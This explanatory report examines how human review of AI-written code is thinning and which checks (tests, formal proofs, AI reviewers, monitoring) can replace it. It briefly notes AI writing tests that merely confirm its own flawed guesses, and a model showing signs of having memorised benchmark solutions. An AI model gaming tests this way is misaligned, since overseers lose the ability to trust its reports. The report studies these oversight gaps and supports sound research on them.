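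For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output for signs of trouble. When he found a fault, he told Claude to change the workflow that had caused it and let the agents correct the code. He could hardly have read everything, because the change added over a million lines, which would take about 35 eight-hour days to read at one line a second.

All of Bun's existing tests passed before the merge. Afterwards, 19 regressions (features that had stopped working) came to light, and Anthropic says all have been fixed. The new version has run inside Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) confirmed that Rust was there by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program.

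The port is strong evidence that one person can supervise an enormous amount of coding, but the conditions were unusually good. The old program's half a million lines already defined what the new one should do. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so the same tests could be run on both versions. The shop's engineer has no earlier system that contains the right rule for duplicate payments, so somebody has to decide what it should be.

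### Where the instructions go

In the Bun port, most instructions reached the agents through documents, tests, other agents and the workflow that assigned their tasks. Sumner wrote few of them as separate prompts. The rulebook applied to every file, so when reviewers kept finding the same mistake, adding one sentence to it could correct all the affected files. A count of human messages would understate Sumner's role, because one message from him could change what 64 agents did next.

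Writing down more in advance also avoids what *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the "clarification spiral". An agent starts on a vague request and guesses at whatever the user left out. The user rejects the result and explains further, and the agent then misunderstands something else. A wrong guess can do a lot of damage when many agents act on it.

Tests can serve as instructions too. If the engineer writes a test in which a customer deliberately buys two identical gift cards, any agent that later changes the payment code has to handle that case, even if no one mentions it. But Wang and colleagues note that developers rarely write tests before prompting. The AI usually writes the tests along with the code, and an agent that has chosen the ten-minute rule may well write a test that confirms it. Before relying on a set of tests, Anthropic recommends checking that the original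 program passes them and a deliberately broken one fails.

Useful tests don't have to exist before the work starts. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs team, translated a program into another programming language over a weekend, producing 165,000 lines of code. He had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on the old and new versions and compared the results. He ran the whole translation three times. After each of the first two attempts, he improved the rules and threw away the code, which was easy to regenerate.

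### Handing over the review as well

Sumner could have judged any line of Bun he chose to read. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build and run a healthcare practice's platform, including scheduling and payroll. They interviewed her in June and August 2026 and checked her account against six months of project records where they could.

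The operator described each feature and approved or revised the agent's approach before it wrote any code. A separate agent, which had not seen the first agent's conversation, reviewed the result. The operator then tried the feature in a private copy of the system. At the end of a session, agents could propose lessons for the project's rulebook, which the main coding agent reread at the start of the next session.

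She alone decided which lessons entered the rulebook and which changes went live. The agents could not access the practice's real data. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she exercised control at the points where an agent's output would last or affect the real system. This took much less of her time than approving each step, and it did not require her to read code.

It also left her dependent on the agents for anything she couldn't test herself. She could open the scheduling page and see whether it worked, but she had to rely on automated monitors to know whether a backup was usable. Several of those monitors turned out to be checking the wrong thing. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure or that the method would work for anyone else.

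## Do people still read the output, and does checking slow the work?

The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study approved changes to a healthcare platform without reading any code. Software teams are often stricter and require a colleague to approve each pull request before merging it. Public projects keep these approvals on record, so outsiders can count them. People still approve most changes, but they check them less closely than in 2024, and checking now delays a good deal of the work.

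### Reviews and comments on public projects

Bodkin and colleagues analysed public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common. A change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. They also counted reviewers' comments on particular lines as a rough measure of attention.

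Throughout the nine months, humans reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use. The share was lower for changes with detected AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But that comparison pools all pull requests, so the busiest projects dominate it. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted projects by their number of regular contributors, the gap disappeared, and both groups were at 78% in June 2026. A few very busy projects probably account for most of the difference.

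Comments fell much further than reviews. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detected AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

| Merged pull requests | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
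| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

The two middle rows come from dividing totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish, and they make the fall look less dramatic. The average reviewed change drew about a quarter fewer comments than in 2024 but was 65% longer, or more than twice as long if it showed signs of AI use. Most of the drop in comments per line comes from longer changes. That still suggests people are reviewing less closely, since a longer change gives them more to question. However, the line counts include files generated by other programs, which reviewers aren't expected to read, and automated reviewers may now raise small points that people used to raise.

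The table leaves out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their share of merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%, and by June 2026 people reviewed only 20% of their changes, down from around half in early 2024. With these accounts included, people reviewed about 68% of all merged changes, down from about 76%. Bodkin and colleagues did not examine what the changes contained, so some may be routine updates that hardly needed review.

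*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, reports much less review, with most pull requests that people wrote with AI closing without explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from people with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas the opposite was true for work without AI.

### Why reviews can hold up while attention falls

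A pull request counts as reviewed whether a colleague spends an hour on it or clicks "approve" after ten seconds. Teams can set up their software to block a merge until someone approves it. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* tells customers to require a code owner's approval even when an AI system also reviews the change. Such a rule can keep review coverage at 100% without ensuring that anyone reads the code.

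Suppose a colleague of the online shop's engineer has five hours a week to review code. In 2024 she receives ten changes a week of 366 lines each, which gives her about five seconds per line. In 2026 she receives twenty changes a week of 603 lines each, which gives her about a second and a half. She approves every change, so her coverage is perfect in both years. But in 2026 the rule that refuses a second order within ten minutes is one line among about 12,000, and she is much less likely to stop and check it.

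### What undetected AI use does to the comparison

Bodkin and colleagues recognised AI use by the traces it leaves, such as a note a tool adds to a change, an agent's account, or a standard name some tools give their working copies. They found these traces in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. The true share made with AI is almost certainly higher, because the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex leaves no note by default, and one common way of merging erases the notes other tools leave.

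Examining the code itself reveals far more AI use. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to spot AI-written functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts the share at around one-third by the end of 2024. A year later, Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in only about 3% of pull requests. The two groups of programmers differ, and the classifier makes mistakes, but so large a gap is hard to explain without a lot of hidden AI use.

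Many changes in the "no AI detected" group probably contain AI-written code, then, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. If half of that group's changes contain AI-written code, and people reviewed them at the same 71% rate as the changes with AI traces, the other half would need a review rate of 87% to produce the group's observed 79%. The real gap would then be 16 points instead of 8.

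Hidden use may also help explain why comment rates in the two groups have converged. It doesn't explain the fall in those rates since early 2024, which appears in both groups and in the 332 projects active in every quarter of the study. The records show that people comment less per line, and they are consistent with AI as the cause. They can't rule out other causes, because by 2026 no group of projects was certain to have stayed free of AI, and automated reviewers spread over the same period.

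### What engineers say about their own reviews

LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026), in a VentureBeat article on the survey, reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

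These answers are consistent if many respondents count a skim as a review. The admissions are more believable than the 82%, because engineers have an obvious reason to say their team reads its code and little reason to say the team doesn't understand it. But the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated code review and benefits if managers conclude that people can't keep up.

In the survey, 45% of respondents also named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Review had become slower since adopting AI for 38% and faster for 25%, and about two-thirds said that pull requests had grown. Part of the problem, according to 68%, is that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

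Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an engineer responsible for payment logic should review any changes to it, no matter who wrote them. At his own company, most low-risk changes ship with no human review. Under such a policy, an engineer would review the shop's duplicate-payment rule, as long as someone recognised it as payment logic rather than a minor repair.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI staff review AI-written code

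Anthropic had trouble keeping up with the code it produced before it automated much of the checking. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the amount of code per engineer grew by 200% in a year, and reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely. Only 16% received substantive comments. That share rose to 54% after the company introduced a team of reviewing agents. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that more faults were found, but the earlier figure shows that most changes got little written feedback when people did the reviewing.

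The team that builds Claude Code relies on AI more than most. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes about 90% of the team's code and that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the program. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, a pace only automated reviewers could manage. The team also found an automated reviewer spending most of its effort on code that predated the change, and acknowledges that it still lacks one of the controls it wants.

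The claim about mental models is less radical than it sounds, because few programmers on a large project ever understood all of the code. They relied on colleagues who each knew a part. It matters more whether someone still understands each part, and we can't tell that from a statement about the whole program.

Members of the team still send some work to a person. Fiona Fung, a manager there, lists legal review, security-sensitive code, and matters of product sense and taste. As an example of taste, she describes asking Claude to turn its logo into a snowman for a holiday theme. The drawing looked more like Mr. Peanut, a snack brand's mascot, and a designer told her how to improve it. Automated tests would not have caught the problem, because the program still ran correctly.

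In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, a manager reports that writing code, writing tests and reorganising old code rarely slow the team down anymore, and that verification, code review and security have become the bottlenecks. Meanwhile, the number of changes keeps growing without anyone requesting them. Anthropic staff told Willison that an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that can watch a chat channel for bug reports and propose fixes, accounts for 65% of the pull requests merged by the company's product engineers.

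Some OpenAI researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He thinks researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven work. They also quote a pseudonymous researcher, roon, who said that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. He estimated that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

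Two researchers are too few to generalize from, and people who post about how they use AI may be its most enthusiastic users. They may also mostly mean code for experiments, which researchers often run once and throw away. Skipping the review is more defensible for that code than for a payment system, although a bug in an experiment can still lead to a wrong conclusion about a model.

### How checking limits the gain from faster writing

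The steps that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the others, a principle known as Amdahl's law. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and checking it takes 20%. If writing becomes ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56 times. If checking also becomes ten times faster, the sped-up share of the work rises to 60%, and the whole job speeds up by 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or 2.17 times.

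The same sums in hours, for a 40-hour week's worth of work, show what happens to the checking:

| | Writing | Checking | Everything else | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 16 | 8 | 16 | 40 | 1 |
| Writing ten times faster | 1.6 | 8 | 16 | 25.6 | 1.56 |
| The same, but the code is 65% longer and she reads all of it | 1.6 | 13.2 | 16 | 30.8 | 1.30 |
| Writing ten times faster, half the time spent on checking | 1.6 | 4 | 16 | 21.6 | 1.85 |
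| Writing and checking both ten times faster | 1.6 | 0.8 | 16 | 18.4 | 2.17 |

Once writing is fast, checking grows from 20% of the engineer's time to 31%, even though she spends no more hours on it. The third row uses the growth in change length implied by Bodkin and colleagues' totals. An engineer who reads every line of the longer code loses almost half of what she gained. One who halves her checking time works at 1.85 times her original speed, and her weekly figures look the same as those of someone who has found a better way to check. This gives people a strong incentive to skim, particularly when a manager is counting pull requests.

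### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed his engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

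The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median one grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, since it also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently stayed at around half. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month, as before,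 and silently approved twice as many.

The delays changed as Amdahl's law would suggest. He et al. found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection, comparing changes by the same author in the same month and adjusting for size. Across the company, the 90th-percentile time for merged changes rose during 2025, peaked near 66 hours, and fell in early 2026. For changes that a person had properly commented on, it peaked near 114 hours and then stayed around 73, compared with 63 before the surge. The company-wide figure fell because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

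This looks much like the fourth row of the table, in which an engineer nearly doubles their output by spending half as long on checks. If the company's reviewers spent the same hours reviewing twice as many changes, each change got half the time. The match is loose because the table's percentages are invented and He and colleagues did not measure review hours.

AI-written changes at the company were about as likely as other changes to get a human reviewer, and they drew slightly more comments. On public projects, the gap in review rates disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted by contributors. Reviewers in both settings seem to have cut back because there was more to review, not because they trusted AI-written code more than their colleagues'.

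He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The proportion of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly, and AI-written changes did not need a disproportionate number of follow-up repairs. These are good reasons to doubt that quality collapsed, but weaker evidence that it held steady, because a team reverts only the faults it notices. The shop's ten-minute rule, for example, would not show up as a revert or a repair until a customer complained and someone traced the complaint to the code.

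Working faster also cost more money. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The raw 2.09 includes the effects of everything that changed at the company over the period. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using it, then subtracted the change among other developers there whose use of AI had stayed the same in those months. If everyone's count rose by 10% because of the new target, for example, the subtraction removes that 10%. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. The main estimate for April 2026 is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, well short of doubling it.

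The method works only if adopters' output would otherwise have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Their output was flat before they adopted AI, which supports this, but developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so energetic people may have used it more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had yet to adopt, estimate the average effect at 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is statistically conclusive. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that builds up over time. We can be fairly confident that AI raised the number of pull requests at this company, but much less confident about the size of the increase.

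The evidence for what caused the decline in human review is weaker. The decline is a single trend at one company, with no comparison group, so He and colleagues only describe it. The company also paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, and the gain in its older code was small and statistically uncertain. For these reasons, He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

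### From written code to released software

After a pull request is merged, the code still has some way to go before it becomes a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the whole process, from writing code to releasing it, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code. The study combined public records with Microsoft's data on which AI tools each developer had used.

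The gains shrank at almost every step from writing code to releasing it. With autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, and opened about 150% more pull requests. They worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, the packaged versions that go to users.

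Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. If the previous step yields *A* times as much and the human effort stays the same, the output of the next step grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is how heavily the step depends on what comes before it, and *σ* is how easily extra material can make up for a shortage of human effort. When *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* −3 and the bottleneck tighter. With *θ* at 0.4, ten times as much code raises the next step's output by a factor of only 1.19, compared with 1.56 under Amdahl's law, and an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more. The predicted gain is small partly because the model holds human effort at the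 later step fixed. Demirer and colleagues call that a significant simplification, since in practice people move their time to wherever work is piling up.

Their evidence that AI tools increased coding is fairly strong for a study without random assignment. They matched each adopter with a developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately. Each matched developer had been similarly active on that date and over the previous 12 weeks. The two groups showed no difference in trend before adoption, and the researchers also ran the test on coding tools without AI. But a developer may install an agent because she is about to start a big project, and matching on past activity can't account for that.

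Demirer and colleagues did not observe how long people spent on review. They infer from the pattern of shrinking gains that people are the bottleneck, so this explanation is less certain than the shrinkage itself. Other factors could produce a similar pattern. Agents may split their work into smaller commits than people do, which would inflate the number of commits. The release measure also records only whether a developer released something, not how much it contained, so a team that releases monthly would show no gain even if each version had twice as many improvements.

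App store data suggest a limit beyond the developers. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores but has changed little on SourceForge, an older download site. Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and that a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or users may need time to discover them. In either case, approving pull requests faster would help little.

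## What can replace a human check?

When agents write code faster than people can read it, companies have a strong reason to look for checks that don't need a person. Whether they can find one depends on the work, because some results are far easier to check than to produce, while others are about as hard to check.

A difficult Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The checker makes sure that the printed digits are unchanged and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. The checker doesn't need to know whether the solver reasoned, guessed or copied. Checking is this quick because the rules define a solution completely and everything the checker needs is on the page.

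Research conclusions are hard to check because much of the evidence is usually missing from the page. Suppose a researcher reports that her training method makes a model 3% more accurate. She may have compared it with a badly tuned rival, or run the experiment forty times and reported the best run. The paper might not reveal either problem, so a careful checker has to repeat much of the work. A design meant to last ten years is even harder to check. An engineer can confirm today that a new database stores and returns records, but not that it will suit the company in 2036, because that depends on products nobody has planned yet.

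Whether a result needs a human check also depends on its form. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research-level mathematics problems whose proofs are hard to judge without expert review. If someone writes such a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step.

### Tests

A passing test establishes that a program handles one chosen case, and people infer the rest.

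SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repairs to public Python projects, shows how often tests go wrong even after careful screening. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. It stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for at least 59.4% of them.

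In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

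OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the 500. If all of them were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and there are signs that it had seen solutions in training. In one case the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced that setting.

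Overly strict tests reject good work, but lenient ones are more dangerous if nobody checks the code afterwards. OpenAI found both kinds in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

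The people responsible for a piece of software may also refuse a change that passes sound tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, some because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they failed to fix the fault or broke something else.

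That half already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, which METR measured by also giving them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. The AI systems were also at a disadvantage because they got one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after comments. The share may well be lower for current agents, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But the maintainers still judged something that the tests did not measure.

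Tests themselves need checking. The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Part of her workflow was to recreate a known failure and see whether the test caught it. Doing the same at the online shop would expose a broken test, but not a missing one. If nobody has thought to test for a customer who buys two identical gift cards, the ten-minute rule will pass every test.

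### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every case, including those nobody thought of. In Lean, the language that OpenAI and many mathematicians use, the writer must state a claim and its proof precisely enough for a computer to read. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If it accepts the proof, the claim holds, barring a fault in the kernel or an inconsistency in the axioms, and nobody needs to trust the author. A writer can temporarily skip a step with the word "sorry", so a complete proof must contain none. Quartz (2026) reports that there were none in the ten proofs of longstanding problems that OpenAI published in August 2026.

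Lean's guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may differ from what the author meant. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is then false for *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, because the left side equals 5. A mistaken definition can instead make a hard theorem easy. If someone defines a class of objects so narrowly that nothing belongs to it, Lean will accept almost any claim about its members.

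The shop could formally prove that its software never charges a customer twice for the same payment. But if the proof defines "same payment" as "same card and same amount within ten minutes", it can be valid and still not help the gift-card customer. A program that never charged anyone would also satisfy the statement. So a person has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, but can skip the proof. This saves a lot of reading when the proof is hundreds of pages long and the statement is one page, and much less when the definitions are new and long.

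OpenAI's claimed solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, gives some idea of how long formal verification takes. The model needed about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Most of those 17 hours may have gone into translating the solution into a formal language, since a kernel, the program that checks formal proofs, can usually check a finished one quickly.

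In October 2026, OpenAI released far more mathematics than people could check. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant as 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives repository figures showing that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization by late November.

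OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release and revised fourteen more. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one withdrawn manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that an error had spread and said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. His argument is good, since Lean would not have accepted a step that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but the later Infobae article credits outside experts.

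Mathematicians have received the rest with both awe and irritation. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, in the proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven notable, and only one had a formal proof.

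Buzzard's count depends partly on whether a theorem is interesting, which Lean can't determine. A certificate also doesn't help a reader understand the argument. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems on the list and couldn't understand the solution. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers think validating everything could take years. Formal proof can settle whether a result is correct, but people still have to work out what it means and whether it matters.

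### Review by another AI system

Most work has no formal statement to prove, so many companies now have a second AI system review it. This is the most flexible substitute for a human check, since the AI can comment on anything from a misspelled label to a doubtful design. It is also the hardest to rely on, because the review is only an opinion.

Anthropic found in a retrospective test that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had reviewed every change. That is a real gain, because those bugs had got past the checks Anthropic used at the time. But since the test included only bugs that people missed, it can't be used to estimate how many of the bugs people caught would have got past the AI reviewer. A company needs to know that before it removes people from the review process.

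Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. This figure measures false alarms, not missed bugs. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious bug in each change would almost never be wrong, but it would miss nearly all the others. Anthropic's system also filters its findings. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that several agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and only findings with enough votes appear. Voting spares engineers false alarms but may discard a real bug that only one agent noticed.

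OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is a rare comparison of AI and human reviewers. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 tasks as broken, while engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks marked 249. The gap was widest for tests that covered too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agent-based review in 4.1%. The engineers may have been too strict in some cases, but the agents seem to have been weakest at noticing what was missing. A reviewer at the shop would have to do the same to think of the gift cards.

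In Ferris and Bonilla's case study, the reviewing agents checked single changes and sometimes searched the whole system for problems. Their findings and real incidents gradually produced a collection of security checks. Ferris and Bonilla compared it with four published standards that had not been used to build it, and found that it covered 69 of 84 items. This is respectable for a project run by someone with no software training, although the models may have learned the standards from their training data. The figure measures how many topics the checks covered, and the study doesn't count the faults that the reviewing agents caught and missed.

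It records how the automated checks misled people. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A separate report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if two of ten checks had crashed and the other eight had passed, it would have shown 100%.

An AI reviewer can also make the same mistake as the AI writer. The agents that built the healthcare platform and those that reviewed it all ran on Claude models. Even a reviewer that doesn't see the writer's reasoning has the same training, and may read an ambiguous request the same way. If one copy responds to "stop the double charges" with a ten-minute rule, the rule will probably look sensible to another.

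The effect on repeated review is easy to calculate. Suppose each review catches a fraction *d* of the faults the model is able to recognize, and a fraction *c* of all faults lies in a blind spot that every copy shares. After *n* reviews, the fraction that remains is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)^*n*.

If *d* is 0.8 and the reviews share no blind spot, three reviews reduce 100 faults to fewer than one. If 15 of the 100 lie in a shared blind spot, three reviews leave about 16, and the fifty-odd rounds that InfoQ reported for one pull request would still leave 15. Even this formula overstates how many faults repeated reviews catch, because it assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the remaining ones.

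A model from another company may have different blind spots. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every automated reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. He reports from his own logs that a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had approved. This 57% is not a general rate, because it comes from one developer's records and he may have sought a second opinion mainly on changes that worried him. Using another company's model doesn't guarantee independence either. OpenAI found traces of SWE-bench solutions in its own models and in Anthropic's and Google's, a sign that their training data overlaps.

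### Monitoring in use

A company can also release a change, watch what happens and undo it if something goes wrong. This tests the software on real users, who do things that no engineer or reviewing agent thought of, but they also suffer the effects of any mistake.

The number of orders the shop wrongly refuses is roughly its daily orders multiplied by the share of customers who get the new rule, the share of their orders that the rule wrongly refuses and the number of days until somebody notices. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 orders a day and releases the rule to 1% of customers. If the rule wrongly refuses one in 50 of their orders and somebody notices after three days, six customers lose an order. The shop can apologize to them and switch the rule off. If it had released the rule to everyone, 600 customers would have lost an order.

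No such switch can recall leaked card numbers or restore records that have no backup. Errors like these may do all their damage before the first alarm, however closely the system is monitored. Monitoring is therefore a good substitute for review only when a mistake does little harm, is easy to see and can be reversed.

The Claude Code team requires no human approval for low-risk changes that pass the automated checks, one person's approval for ordinary product changes and two people's for the riskiest, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* (2026). New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, behind a switch that the team can turn off without releasing new software. Wang reports that merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%.

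The total number of undone changes could still have risen. If 50 of 1,000 changes were undone before, doubling the changes and cutting the rate by 40% would give 60 of 2,000. The models also improved over those months, so the lower rate can't all be credited to the new process. But the team tracks reverts and incidents to limit how far it cuts human review, and it counts time spent repairing bad code as part of the cost.

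Small releases can miss rare faults, which take many orders to show up. If the new rule wrongly refuses one order in 1,000, and 100 orders a day go through it, there is a 74% chance that it wrongly refuses none in the first three days. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the shop would need about 3,000 orders in a row without a wrongful refusal, which would take a month. The equivalent trial for the ten-year database would take about ten years.

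A monitor can also check the wrong thing. On the healthcare platform, several monitors confirmed that backup steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. Another mistook a long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service. Ferris and Bonilla consider this the most serious incident. It would have done much less harm if the monitor had been limited to raising alarms.

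### The verification gap, and which checks could end first

Research agents now often produce complete papers, and readers usually have none of these substitutes. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what such agents produce and what anyone can confirm the "verification gap". They examined 24 working systems, mostly in computing and AI. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% released the random seeds (the starting numbers that make a run repeatable) or records needed to reproduce a result. Only 38% described any method for checking that a finding was new.

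These are rates of disclosure, so a system that published nothing may still have been right. The sample is also small, and two people coding the same papers agreed less about novelty checks than about released files. The findings on self-directed research are more informative. Nine systems could run the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising, but seven of them mechanically reran their experiments, and only its creators vouched for the eighth's validation. The ninth was validated externally, against physical measurements, but it predated agents built on language models.

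Ding and colleagues rank checks from formal verifiers at the top, through tests and physical experiments, down to human judgment and finally a model's opinion. If we also consider how quickly errors appear and whether people can undo them, human checking could end in roughly this order:

| Order | Kind of work | What can replace the person | What may still need a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puzzles, and proofs of a formal statement that people have already agreed | A program that checks the answer completely | Nothing, as far as correctness goes |
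| 2 | Translating a program that has thorough tests | Running the old and new versions on the same cases | Behaviour that no case covers |
| 3 | Small, reversible software changes | Tests, AI review and gradual release | Deciding which changes really are small |
| 4 | Software that handles money, security or private data | The same checks, but only in part | The rules themselves, and errors that nobody can undo |
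| 5 | New mathematics | Formal proof, once someone has written it | What the statement means and whether it matters |
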